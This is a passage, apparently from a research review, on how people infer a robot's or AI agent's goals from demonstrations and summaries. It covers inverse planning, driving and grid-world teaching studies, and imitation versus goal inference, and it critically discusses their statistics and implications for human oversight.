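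Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the consequences of actions change, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can imply almost anything about the new behaviour. The result covers rewards that depend on how an action turns out, as the second robot's do. It concerns which reward functions the evidence permits, and most of those would seem bizarre to a person.

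Demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can resolve much of the ambiguity, at least for agents whose choices are partly random in a known way (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). A clip from the rainy season would distinguish the two delivery robots. An overseer who knows how the new setting will differ can ask for such a clip or have someone simulate it, but if nobody foresees the rain, the overseer can only guess which robot the company has bought.

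## Reasoning back from behaviour to a goal

Most people who watch a delivery robot drive around a patch of mud would quickly settle on an explanation, most likely that the robot is avoiding the mud, without considering every reward function that fits the route. One theory from cognitive science is that people know roughly how a sensible agent pursues a goal and apply this knowledge in reverse, looking for a goal that would have made the behaviour sensible.

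Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give this theory a mathematical form. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do, while an inverse planner starts with what somebody did and works out the goal. She begins with a rough idea of how likely each goal is. For each goal, she then imagines what an agent pursuing it would probably do, and she raises her belief in the goals that fit what she saw. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

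P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The viewer calculates the right-hand side for every goal and scales the results so they add up to 1.

An inverse planner takes account of obstacles as well as the direction of movement. Suppose a figure in a maze turns its back on a gem and walks to a door. If the shortest route to the gem goes through the door, a figure that wanted the gem would walk away from it at first, so an inverse planner would keep the gem as a possible goal. A viewer who assumed that agents want whatever they move towards would rule it out. If there were an open path straight to the gem, the same walk would be evidence that the figure wanted something else.

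The theory also covers prediction. The model in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) infers an agent's goal and then predicts how the agent will act in new situations or when the obstacles change. An overseer needs both steps. Once she knows the figure wants the gem, she can predict the route it will take if someone locks the door, even though she has never seen it go that way.

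Much of the support comes from experiments in which people watch simple figures move through mazes and judge the figures' goals. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, reports two of them. In one, people judged the goal while the figure was still moving, and in the other, in hindsight. The researchers compared the answers with several versions of the model.

A related theory, the naive utility calculus of Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, also covers how much an agent wants something. People expect agents to seek rewards and avoid effort, so they can infer the size of a reward from the effort an agent accepts to get it. If a child climbs a fence for an apple and ignores a pear on the ground, the child must like apples much more than pears. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), children reason about beliefs and desires this way by age five, though it is an open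 question whether infants do.

### Agents that make mistakes

A viewer who assumed perfect planning would be easy to mislead. If an agent took one wasted step on its way to the gem, she would rule out the gem for good. Inverse-planning models therefore usually assume that the agent tends to choose well but sometimes slips, and that it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The model in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) uses a common formula for this:

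P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−cost / T)

Here, an action's cost is the cost of the lowest-cost plan that begins with that action and reaches the goal. The temperature T sets how often the agent makes mistakes.

Suppose an agent can step left or right. Stepping left makes its trip to a red gem two steps shorter than stepping right would, and its trip to a blue gem two steps longer. With T at 1, an agent that wanted the red gem would step left 88% of the time, and one that wanted the blue gem would step left 12% of the time. A viewer who initially thought the two gems equally likely to be the goal would be 88% sure it was the red one after seeing one step to the left. With T at 4, the agent would take the longer route more often, so the viewer would be only 62% sure.

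Ying and colleagues compared their model's estimates with the judgements of 120 people, who watched animations of a human and a robot working together to fetch one of four gems. Locked doors blocked the way, each door needed a key of the same colour, and only the human could pick up a gem. At four or five points in each animation, participants selected every gem that the team might be after. Half of the participants also read an instruction that the human had given the robot at the start, such as a request for the blue key. The model's estimates correlated with people's judgements at R = 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. People who read the instruction worked out the goal sooner and with less uncertainty.

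A high correlation shows that people and the model agree, but not that either is right. If an ambiguous route misled both in the same way, the correlation would be just as high. The task also suited the theory, because the four possible goals were in plain view and Ying and colleagues made the routes with a planning program, though they edited some by hand to make them more varied and ambiguous. An overseer watching a trained agent has no guarantee that it plans sensibly or that its goal is visible on the screen.

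An agent can also plan badly by being short-sighted, not only by making random slips. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes people who take an object from a robot with whichever grip is most comfortable at the time, even if they will have to twist an arm or change grip to put it where they want it. A viewer who assumed that they were thinking ahead might conclude that they did not intend to put it there. Dragan's models are meant for robots that watch people, but someone watching a short-sighted machine could make the same mistake.

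### Do people read machines the same way?

Huang and colleagues assume in their driving study that people infer a robot's objective from its behaviour much as they infer a person's goals. As evidence they cite Baker and colleagues and the naive utility calculus, both of which describe how people understand agents in general. The experiment by Ying and colleagues includes a robot, but participants judged the shared goal of a human and a robot, partly from the human's movements. Neither study ran a direct test, which would involve showing two groups the same recordings and letting one group believe that a person was in control.

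To infer how much an agent wants something, a viewer needs to know how much effort or penalty its actions involve. People can judge this for other people because they know what it is like to climb a fence or carry a heavy bag, but they may be wrong about a machine. A warehouse robot that crosses the whole building for one small parcel seems keen to get it, but its reward function may barely penalise the trip and heavily penalise a slight turn.

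People can nevertheless read a goal from a machine's movements, even when the machine fails to reach it. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019), a doctoral thesis by the driving study's first author, describes a robot arm trying to lift a cup that is too heavy for it. If the arm grasps the cup, backs away and tries again, a viewer can't easily tell what it was trying to do. Huang and her co-authors wrote a program that looks for the movement most like a successful lift that keeps the hand in place. The arm then raises its elbow while holding the cup. In a user study, people were better at identifying both the task and the reason for the failure from such movements than from repeated failed attempts.

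The designers of that arm knew its goal and shaped the movement to display it. An overseer looking for an unintended objective does not have that help, and a movement designed to look purposeful could even mislead her if the designers were wrong about the robot's goal.

### A model of the imperfect viewer

In the gem mazes, the viewer has to work out where the agent is going. In the driving study, she already knows where the car is going, because it is either merging right or driving straight on. She has to work out how it weighs speed, closeness to other traffic and so on, and her only evidence is how it drives. Huang and colleagues therefore needed a model of someone who infers weights rather than destinations.

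The simulated viewer starts with 1,000 possible sets of weights, drawn at random and all equally likely. For each set, the program works out the best path in the scene and compares it with the path the car took. The models differ in what the viewer does when the two paths don't match.

A viewer who reasons exactly rules out every set of weights under which the car's path was less than perfect. Because people can't always spot a slightly imperfect path, Huang and colleagues proposed two more forgiving rules, which depend on the distance *d* between the path the car took and the path that a set of weights would have produced. Under one rule, the viewer rules out a set only if *d* is greater than a cut-off, τ. Under the other, she multiplies her belief in each set by exp(−λd), which lowers it more for a worse fit but never rules the set out. A larger λ makes her belief fall more sharply as *d*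 grows.

Suppose only two sets of weights are possible and the viewer thinks they are equally likely. The car's path is the best possible under the true weights, so *d* is 0 for that set. Under the false weights, *d* is 2.

| Rule | Support for the true and false weights | Belief in the true weights after one scene | After three such scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact elimination | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
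| Cut-off at τ = 3 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighting with λ = 0.5 | 1 and 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The viewer with a cut-off learns nothing from this kind of scene, however often she sees it, while the viewer who weights the evidence learns a little each time. The first viewer needs a scene in which the false weights would have led to a path more than 3 away from the real one. A program that picks clips for one viewer could therefore choose badly for the other.

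Huang and colleagues tried three ways of measuring the distance:

- Reward distance is the number of points by which the car's path falls short of the best path, scored with the weights under consideration. It suits a viewer who has trouble telling a good path from a slightly better one.
- Euclidean distance is the average gap between the car's positions on the two paths, moment by moment. It suits a viewer who confuses paths that look alike.
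- Strategy distance is zero if both paths use the same broad manoeuvre, such as merging behind the other car, and infinite if they don't. It suits a viewer who notices only the manoeuvre.

These measures can disagree. Passing a metre closer to another car might lose many points under cautious weights, so the reward distance would be large, but a viewer might not see the difference on a screen. With the strategy distance, the cut-off and the weighting give the same result, because any mismatch completely rules out a set of weights. This leaves five models of an imperfect viewer, plus the exact model.

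One of the five has the same formula as maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that assumes a perfect viewer and an agent that makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues assume the reverse. If the distance is measured in reward and the viewer weights the evidence, the two assumptions lead to identical beliefs. An experimenter who saw only the viewer's conclusions therefore could not tell whether the viewer thought the car made driving mistakes or was herself unsure which path was best.

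The researchers chose τ and λ by trying powers of ten from 0.00001 to 100,000, rather than estimating them from people's answers. They kept the value that led the program to choose the most different clips, provided that the clips after the first still raised the viewer's belief in the true weights by at least 0.1. They reasoned that people can learn from examples but need more than one or two. The choice matters, because when Huang later simulated viewers who were twice as reluctant to rule weights out, none of the clip selections taught them much. A model that did badly with real viewers may therefore have had the right form but the wrong value of τ or λ.

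### Teaching people how a car drives

The study drew its clips from 21,216 simulated highway scenes, each with three lanes and one car besides the agent's. In two thirds of them, the agent's car could pursue its objective without reacting to the other car. The remaining scenes were of three types, each with two broad options. When the other car was in its target lane, the agent's car could merge in front or behind. When the other car was ahead in the same lane, it could follow or overtake. When the other car was close behind, it could speed up or move over.

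For each of the six models, a program built a set of up to ten clips by repeatedly adding the scene that most increased the simulated viewer's belief in the true weights. It chose only one clip for the exact viewer. In that scene, every false set of weights would have led to a path at least slightly different from the real one, so the viewer could rule them all out from that clip alone.

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each of them the clips chosen for one model. At the end they asked what the car's two possible goals had been, and excluded the 30 people who answered wrongly, which left 161. The test had six new scenes, two of each type. In each scene, participants saw four possible paths, two for each manoeuvre, and picked the one that best matched the car's driving style. They also rated their confidence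 from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was this rating, made negative if the answer was wrong.

Among the imperfect viewers, the Euclidean distance gave the best results and the reward distance the worst, though the differences between the three distances were not quite statistically significant (p = .07). Huang and colleagues suggest that people keep an explanation in mind when the path it predicts looks like the one they saw, whatever the difference in reward. Using a cut-off rather than weighting made no clear difference. The best single model combined the Euclidean distance with a cut-off, and people who saw its clips scored significantly higher than those who saw the exact model's single clip (p = .025). If the clips were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one in 40 such experiments.

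That result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose the best-scoring of five models and then used the same scores to compare it with the exact model. A strict correction for five comparisons would raise the p-value to .125. Most of the other imperfect-viewer models did little better than the exact one.

Another 33 people, 28 of whom passed the attention check, watched eight clips from randomly chosen scenes, as if they had met the car by chance. People who watched the best model's clips did better, but not significantly (p = .23). The researchers had generated 1,000 random sets of clips, ranked them by how much an exact viewer would learn, and used the middle one to avoid an unusually lucky or unlucky set. But in their simulations, an exact viewer learned the true weights from every set they tried, including the random one. Many of the 1,000 sets may therefore have tied, and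 if so, the middle one was not necessarily typical for real people.

No group came close to a perfect score, with group averages between about −2.5 and 1.5 on a scale from −7 to 7. A person who guessed at random and always gave a confidence of 5 would average −2.5, and one who gave the same confidence and was right 65% of the time would average 1.5. Real participants varied their confidence, so the averages only roughly indicate how many answers were right. Still, they suggest that people were wrong about the car fairly often, even with the best clips.

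### Seeing one manoeuvre but not the other

People's scores depended on which manoeuvres they had seen, and hardly at all on how many clips they had watched (r = .03). They did well on a test scene if a clip had shown the car making the manoeuvre that the scene called for. People who had seen only the opposite manoeuvre did worse than those who had seen neither.

To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted "helpful" examples. If three clips show the car merging behind and none show it merging in front, the count is 3 for a test scene in which the car merges behind and −3 for one in which it merges in front. If no clips show merging, both counts are 0. The count correlated strongly with people's scores (r = .83), but the researchers devised it after noticing the pattern in the same data, so some of the fit is to be expected. They also correlated group averages, which smooths out differences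 between individuals.

It is odd that an example could do harm. Someone who reasons about weights should treat a merge behind another car as evidence of how much the merging car values distance from traffic, and still expect it to merge in front when there is plenty of room. Participants instead seem to have concluded that this car merges behind. Some may have assumed that the clips were typical of the car's driving, in which case it was reasonable to infer from three merges behind and none in front that it rarely or never merges in front.

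Either way, a summary could leave an overseer with a worse idea of the car than she started with. Three clips of patient merging might persuade her that the car never cuts in, when in fact it cuts in whenever the gap is large enough. The single clip chosen for the exact viewer is an extreme example, since it can show at most one manoeuvre in one type of scene. This may explain part of the best model's advantage over the exact model, regardless of how well either describes human reasoning.

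Huang and colleagues then changed the program to add clips of any missing manoeuvres once further clips would teach the simulated viewer little. They recruited 63 more people and kept 53 after the attention check. One group saw the best model's clips with these additions. The other saw one randomly chosen scene for each manoeuvre, including the scenes where the other car didn't matter. For comparison, the researchers reused the scores of the earlier groups that had seen the best model's clips or random clips without additions.

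Participants who saw the best model's clips with the additions scored highest of the four groups, beating those who saw the original random clips (p = .049). Random clips that covered every manoeuvre did not produce significantly higher scores than the original random clips (p = .159). Huang and colleagues conclude that coverage and a good model of the viewer work best together. They acknowledge that they did not correct the .049 for the number of comparisons, and correcting for even two would raise it above the usual threshold of .05. The old and new groups took part in separate rounds, so their participants may also have differed in other ways.

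The paper misreports the effect of coverage across all four groups. It gives F(1,107) = 1.82 with p = .07, but an F value of 1.82 with those degrees of freedom corresponds to a p-value of about .18. The p-value would be right if 1.82 were a *t* statistic, so the "F" may be a typo. Huang repeats both numbers in the thesis. If the F value is correct, the experiment provides little evidence that coverage helps in general, and the case for it rests mainly on the pattern found in the first round.

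### What else the viewers may have been doing

All the simulated viewers knew the five features in the car's reward function, but the real viewers may have overlooked some. Huang later simulated viewers who ignored either acceleration or turning, and they learned much less from the clips. An exact viewer learned almost nothing. In half of the teaching scenes, removing the ignored feature while keeping the other weights the same would have changed the best path, so this viewer ruled out weights that were otherwise correct.

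Simulated viewers that ignored acceleration learned best from clips chosen with the Euclidean distance and a cut-off, as did the people in the real study. Huang takes this as a hint that the participants had also overlooked acceleration, which is easier to feel in a moving car than to see in a video. If so, an overseer watching video could miss a fault that a passenger would notice immediately, such as a habit of braking too hard.

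Simulated viewers who considered a feature that the car did not use learned as well as those who considered only the features it used. But Huang counted viewers as correct if they had the right trade-offs among the features the car used, whatever they believed about the extra one. A viewer could therefore pass while wrongly believing that the car avoids turning, and an engineer certifying the car would want to know about that mistake.

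The method also requires a known reward function and assumes that the car always takes the best path. Huang notes that it can't be applied directly to agents trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating people, because they aren't guaranteed to behave optimally for any objective.

Huang and colleagues accept that their models do not fully capture how people extrapolate from examples. In a thesis, Huang compares the predictions of the five imperfect-viewer models with the average confidence that each group of participants gave to each path. The correlations are between .34 and .40, so each model accounts for at most about 16% of the variation in the average ratings.

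That is far below the 0.96 that Ying and colleagues report, but the tasks were very different. In the gem mazes, people chose among four visible destinations, and the answer was often obvious by the end of an animation. In the driving study, they had to judge a balance among five features from a handful of short clips. Inverse planning may describe well how people work out where an agent is going, but much less well how they work out what it would give up to get there. An overseer who wants to know whether a car will trade safety for speed has to make the second, harder kind of judgement.

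Huang got a better fit by assuming that people also compare a new scene with the clips they remember. In this combined model, a viewer expects a path only if it is both likely, given what she has inferred about the car's objective, and similar to something she has seen the car do. The correlations rose to between .40 and .61, depending on which of the five inference models was used.

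## Predicting by resemblance to cases already seen

Huang's combined model fitted people's answers better because it gave weight to the particular clips they had watched. Some viewers may just find the clip most like the new scene and expect the same action again, without any idea of what the car is trading off.

Lage and colleagues take this account from two older ideas in psychology. In Medin and Shaffer's exemplar theory (1978), people classify a new object by comparing it with objects they remember. They call an animal a dog because it resembles dogs they have met, without consulting a definition. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) distinguish two systems that people use to choose their own actions. The model-based system works out where each action would lead and how good the result would be, while the model-free system relies on past experience of the same situation. A commuter uses the model-free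 system when she takes her usual road out of habit, and the model-based system when she hears that a bridge has closed and plans a new route. Daw and colleagues studied people who learned by acting, so it was a guess that people also have both systems when they watch someone else.

Matching new cases to familiar ones can sometimes give better predictions than looking for a goal. Someone who watched the CoinRun agent in its training levels and tried to infer its goal would probably have said it was to get the coin, and would have expected the agent to go after a coin placed elsewhere. Someone who just expected it to keep running right would have been correct, but would have had little idea what it would do in a level that ran from right to left.

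### How actions spread between similar cases

The imitating viewer in Lage and colleagues' simulations is an algorithm called a Gaussian random field. It links every pair of situations by a number that says how similar they are. Situations in the summary have a score of 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for any other. For each remaining situation *s*, the score for an action is a weighted average over all the other situations *s′*:

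score(s) = Σ similarity(s, s′) × score(s′) ÷ Σ similarity(s, s′)

Most of the scores on the right-hand side are unknown too, so the algorithm solves all the equations together.

Suppose a summary shows that Ann received a drug and Ben did not, and the viewer has to predict whether Carl and Dana did. Carl's blood tests have a similarity of 3 to Ann's and 1 to Dana's. Dana's have a similarity of 1 to Ben's, and every other pair has a similarity of 0. Carl's score is then (3 + Dana's score) ÷ 4, and Dana's is half of Carl's, which gives 0.86 for Carl and 0.43 for Dana. With a cut-off of 0.5, the algorithm predicts the drug for Carl but not for Dana. Dana's score is close to the cut-off even though her tests have no similarity to Ann's, because Ann's treatment raises Carl's score, which raises Dana's.

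This calculation doesn't represent what the drug does or what the doctor hopes to achieve. A program builds a summary for such a viewer by trying each situation not yet included and adding the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere. It repeats this until the summary is full. For the viewer who uses IRL, Lage and colleagues adapted Brown and Niekum's teaching method. If the runs this method picks don't fill the summary, the program adds random ones.

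### Summaries made for the wrong learner

Lage and colleagues then gave each kind of summary to both simulated viewers, in three settings:

- a nine-by-nine grid world with tiles in five colours, worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100 points
- a small Pac-Man maze with one piece of food and one ghost
- a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent looks at six measurements of a patient and decides whether to give each of two drugs.

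Each viewer generally did best with the summary made for it, and usually much worse with the other. When each had its own summary, the imitating viewer predicted actions more accurately than the IRL viewer in Pac-Man and the HIV task, but less accurately in the grid world.

The rule about matching had two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the IRL viewer did as well with the imitation summary as with its own. In the HIV task, the imitating viewer mispredicted many of the agent's actions after seeing one of the IRL summaries, but the treatment policy it reconstructed earned nearly as much reward as the agent's. This viewer would therefore have scored worse on predicted actions than on reward.

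*Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), a shorter companion paper, again found no grid-world summary that worked well for both kinds of viewer, but some summaries for Pac-Man and HIV treatment came closer. In the HIV task, IRL summaries made of runs of two or three steps worked better for imitating viewers than those made of runs of four. Each summary could show 24 situations, enough for twelve runs of two but only six runs of four, so the shorter runs may have helped by showing more variety.

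The grid-world result partly reflects the information each viewer had. The imitating viewer had the colours of a tile and its neighbours, while the IRL viewer could plan a route across the whole map. If the nearest valuable tile is three steps away, matching by neighbouring colours cannot reveal it.

### What people did with the same summaries

For the human study, Lage and colleagues recruited 147 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person did either the HIV task or the grid world and saw one summary, made for either an imitating viewer or an IRL viewer. The HIV summaries had 12 situations, drawn as bar graphs with the treatment written above. The grid-world summaries had 24 situations, drawn as arrows on a coloured map. Imitation summaries showed separate situations, while IRL summaries showed runs of three or four steps. After three practice questions, participants predicted the agent's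 action in nine new situations and then described how they had decided. The summary stayed on the screen throughout.

The table gives the share of the nine predictions that people and the two algorithms got right.

| Task and summary | Imitating algorithm | IRL algorithm | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, imitation summary | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| HIV, IRL summary | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
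| Grid world, imitation summary | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Grid world, IRL summary | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants said they had compared the new graphs with those in the summary. Only one participant described a purpose, writing that treatment A "is used to decrease middle ones", meaning the bars in the middle of the graph. People did significantly better with the imitation summary, getting about one more answer in nine right. The imitating algorithm also did better with that summary, whereas the IRL algorithm did much better with the other one.

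In the grid world, the choice of summary made no significant difference. Here 27% of participants described a goal, usually to reach a blue tile by the shortest route, and 15% described matching. The other descriptions were too vague to classify. The 20 people who described a goal got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described matching.

Every group's average score was far below that of an algorithm working from its own summary. Even the better HIV group predicted wrongly more than half the time.

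### How far to trust the descriptions

In the grid world, the difference between 0.66 for participants who described a goal and 0.27 for those who described matching may separate people who worked out the agent's goal from people who didn't, whatever method they started with. Participants gave their descriptions after making their predictions, so those who had noticed that the agent kept heading for blue could easily say so. Those who had looked for a goal and found none would have had to write something else, perhaps that they had followed the nearby arrows or guessed. The difference therefore doesn't establish that looking for a goal improves prediction. The averages support this reading, because participants with vague answers must also have scored about 0.27 for the overall results to be 0.38 and 0.37.

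The answers were also sorted roughly. One author classified them and a second checked the result, which is a weaker safeguard than having two people classify them separately. An answer from one participant who "looked at what they did in the squares around it" was classified as unclear, although others that described copying the surrounding arrows were classified as matching. Another unclear answer described working out which colours the agent preferred to move towards, which sounds like inferring a goal. The appendix lists 14 grid-world answers as matching, but the comparison of scores includes only 11.

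In the HIV task, Lage and colleagues disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements so that participants couldn't draw on what they already knew. This also made it very hard to infer a goal. One participant complained of being "unsure what each bar represents (good or bad?)". Someone who doesn't know whether a high bar means health or illness can do little except compare the graph with ones they have already seen. The 78% therefore reflects what people do when they can't tell what would count as success, and they might act differently after watching a doctor treat a familiar illness.

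People may also have done better with the imitation summary in that task because its graphs were more varied. It showed graphs from twelve separate patients, whereas the IRL summary showed four runs of three, and consecutive graphs in a run may look much alike. More variety might help people however they reason. A third group shown twelve randomly chosen graphs would have helped to test this, but the study had only the two summaries.

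The researchers also picked the nine questions to bring out the contrast between the algorithms. Across all the unseen HIV situations, the imitating algorithm scored 0.89 with its own summary and 0.76 with the IRL one, but on the nine questions it scored 0.67 and 0.33. People's advantage with the imitation summary might therefore have been smaller on a typical set of questions. Each condition also used only one summary, so even with more participants, the study could not have shown whether other summaries made by the same method would have worked as well.

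The grid-world answers cast doubt on whether people infer goals the way the IRL algorithm does. Eight of the 36 people who saw the imitation summary described a goal, as did 12 of the 39 who saw the IRL summary. Those eight predicted about as well as those 12, even though the IRL algorithm scored only 0.22 with the imitation summary. Several participants mentioned that the agent stopped on blue tiles, which suggests a simple shortcut of assuming that the agent wanted to go wherever it stopped. That would be enough to find the colour worth 100 points, but not to learn how the agent ranks the other four.

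### Which cases look alike

A viewer who matches cases may judge similarity differently from how the designers intended. Suppose a summary shows a patient with bars of height 2, 4 and 6 who received drug A, and another with bars of 6, 6 and 8 who received drug B. A new patient has bars of 5, 7 and 9. A viewer who compares heights predicts drug B, because each bar is within one unit of the second patient's. Someone who compares shapes instead predicts drug A, because the bars rise in equal steps like the first patient's.

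Lage and colleagues found both habits among participants in the HIV task. In the grid world, people matched cases by the colour of the tile, by the nearest arrow or by the direction of most arrows in the same column, although they had been told that only colour mattered.

Position was still somewhat useful as a clue, because two neighbouring tiles often have the same nearest blue tile, so the agent will tend to move in the same direction from both. The colour of the agent's tile is a less useful clue, since from a green tile the agent may move in any direction, depending on where the blue ones are. Lage and colleagues suggest that people's different choice of features may have helped them beat the mismatched algorithms in the grid world.

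Copying a neighbouring arrow on the map works only while the map stays the same. An engineer might learn from clips that a delivery robot turns left at the bakery and predict its route through that street perfectly, without noticing that it turns left to avoid mud. She would pass a test on the same streets, even though her predictions would fail once the mud dried or the robot moved to another town.

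### When people look for a goal

Since people's own accounts of their reasoning are unreliable, psychologists have designed tasks in which copying and goal inference lead to different choices. In *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2019), participants watched videos of a partner choosing between three slot machines that paid out coloured tokens. Only one colour was valuable at any time, and it changed without warning. The partner knew which colour it was, but the participants had to work it out. Between videos, they played for themselves. One machine was unavailable on each turn, and which one varied. Participants who repeated the partner's recent choices would therefore often pick a different machine from participants who had worked out the valuable colour.

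People used both methods. They relied more on goal inference when the valuable colour changed often and each machine gave out mainly one colour, so it was easy to see which machine served the goal. They relied more on copying when the valuable colour rarely changed and the machines gave out a more even mixture. Goal inference had a weight of 60% in the first condition and 47% in the second, according to the best-fitting of the models that the researchers later used for the replication. In the replication, which also had 30 participants, the weights were 55% and 43%. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that people rely more on whichever method has been giving more reliable predictions.

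This would explain why the HIV participants matched graphs, since they had no way to tell what the treatments were for. It also suggests that when an agent has steady habits and its actions have effects that are hard to follow, the people overseeing it would tend to learn its habits and stop asking what it is after. An unintended objective could then go unnoticed for a long time.

People can also simplify their reasoning about goals without abandoning it. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations with Plan Predictability Bias* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants saw part of an agent's path among scattered components and judged which product it wanted to make. The predictions of a full inverse planning model correlated with their judgements at 0.765, and the fit worsened as the tasks grew more complex. Adding a bias towards predictable plans raised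 the correlation to 0.916 and removed this decline. The researchers designed the tasks to make the two models disagree, so the difference may be smaller in everyday cases.

Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, used a fishing game to test whether people try harder when a decision is important, as an overseer might be expected to. Participants watched a mentor choose boats to catch whichever fish was valuable that day. In the key sequence, the mentor took a boat with a 20% chance of catching it, then one with an 80% chance, then the 20% boat again. Both times the mentor took the 20% boat, the only alternative had no chance. Participants then chose between the 20% and the 80% boat, so copying the mentor's latest choice meant taking the worse one.

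The 226 participants chose the better boat 62% of the time on average. Making the fish worth ten times as much had no detectable effect. Levy and colleagues think the goal may have been so easy to infer that people would have saved no effort by not inferring it. A harder problem might produce a different result, but this experiment gives no reason to think that telling overseers a decision matters will make them look for a goal.

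Participants in both games made their own choices after watching a person or a virtual mentor over many turns. Predicting an AI agent from a handful of clips is a different task, so people may divide their effort differently. People also vary in how they learn from watching others. *Emulation and Imitation during Observational Learning* (2025) sorted more than 1,000 people who did a version of the slot-machine task online into four groups: those who mainly copied, those who mainly inferred goals, those who mixed the two and those who did neither.

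A summary made for one of these groups may work badly for another, and adjusting it to each person's beliefs only partly solves the problem. A method in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) chooses demonstrations based on what the viewer believes about the agent's reward, and assumes that she updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule. That assumption fails for a viewer who predicts only by comparing new cases with ones she has seen, because she has no beliefs about the reward to update.

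## Choosing demonstrations to suit the viewer

Most programs that adapt demonstrations to the viewer assume that the viewer forms beliefs about the agent's reward. If that is true, a program that tracks those beliefs can choose clips that would correct them. The viewer might then get closer to what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the same number of clips.

Some kinds of adaptation need no record of the viewer's beliefs. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that people did better on difficult tests when the program favoured simple scenes and made patterns easy to discover. They also tried building up the material in stages, but this had no strong effect. The group's later work kept the emphasis on simplicity and patterns. Among equally informative scenes, its program picks one with little clutter that looks like the previous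 scene, so the viewer can more easily see what has changed.

### Showing viewers what they don't expect

How much a demonstration teaches depends on what the viewer thought the robot might do instead. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) generates these alternatives by varying one action at a time. Some of the resulting paths would never occur to a person, such as one in which the robot first avoids mud and later drives through it, which is not the best path under any set of reward weights. Lee and colleagues (2022) used complete paths that a viewer might expect given what she has already seen.

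Their program works as follows:

1. Start from every set of weights that the viewer might have in mind. Before the first demonstration, the program assumes only that she expects each step to cost the robot something.
2. Draw a sample of these sets.
3. For each scene it could show and each set in the sample, work out the path that a viewer with those weights would expect. Where this differs from the robot's real path, the scene rules out some weights.
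4. Show the scene that rules out the most.
5. Remove those weights from the range, draw a new sample and repeat until no scene would rule out any more.

Suppose the viewer has to work out the most extra steps the delivery robot will take to recharge its battery. The true limit is 3.5, and at first she thinks it could be anything from 0 to 12. The program samples three limits she might believe in, 1, 5 and 9 steps, and compares three scenes.

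| Extra steps needed to recharge | Expected by a viewer who believes 1, 5 or 9 | What the robot does | Limits still possible | Old range ÷ new range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | skip, recharge, recharge | recharges | 2 to 12 | 1.2 |
| 4 | skip, recharge, recharge | skips | 0 to 4 | 3 |
| 8 | skip, skip, recharge | skips | 0 to 8 | 1.5 |

The program shows the scene with four extra steps, which cuts the range to a third. It then samples new beliefs between 0 and 4. Nobody with a belief in that range would expect the robot to take eight extra steps, so showing the eight-step scene wouldn't narrow the range further, and the program shows the one with two extra steps. The real program handles three weights at once. It treats each set of weights as a point on a sphere and compares areas of the surface instead of ranges.

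Huang and colleagues' driving program drew 1,000 sets of weights at the start and never drew more. Lee and colleagues point out that the result therefore depends heavily on which sets the program drew.

### Better on hard tests, worse on easy ones

Lee and colleagues tried the method on 216 people recruited online and excluded four with unusually low scores. Each person learned about robots in three small grid worlds. One robot delivered packages, lost points for mud and gained them for recharging. Another lost different numbers of points for crossing two kinds of tile. The third lost fewer points per step if it picked up a skateboard or followed a marked path. Abstract shapes and colours stood in for the mud and other objects, so participants couldn't guess their value from everyday life. The researchers told participants which features mattered, and participants had to infer their weights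 from five demonstrations, or seven in the skateboard world.

Participants then predicted the robot's whole path in six new scenes per task. An answer counted as correct only if no other path would have earned the robot more reward. To rate each test's difficulty, the researchers imagined a viewer who knew whether each thing raised or lowered the robot's reward, but not by how much. A test was easy if most of the weights consistent with that knowledge led to the right path, and hard if few did. Participants got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. They seem to have learned which things raised or lowered the reward much better than how much each one mattered relative to the others.

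A perfect reasoner should have done far better than the participants. The program aims to keep choosing demonstrations until no scene in the task would narrow the weights any further. At that point, every remaining set of weights agrees with the robot's path in every scene. The researchers calculated that all the versions of the demonstrations in the study left the same range of weights. The demonstrations therefore contained the information people needed, and most of the failures on hard tests came from how people used it.

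Half of the participants saw demonstrations chosen by the new method, and half saw those chosen by the 2021 method. The new method made no significant difference overall (p = .49). It lowered scores on easy tests from 90% to 83% and raised them on hard tests from 37% to 44%. Each person took six tests at each level, so each change amounts to less than half a correct answer per person. The gain on hard tests was only just significant (p = .048).

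Some participants in each half also encountered the features gradually. In the delivery task, for example, the program could start with mud and steps, move on to recharging and steps, and then combine all three. The average scores of the four resulting groups were as follows.

| Demonstrations chosen by | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | no | 91% | 39% | 67% |
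| 2021 method | yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| New method | no | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| New method | yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

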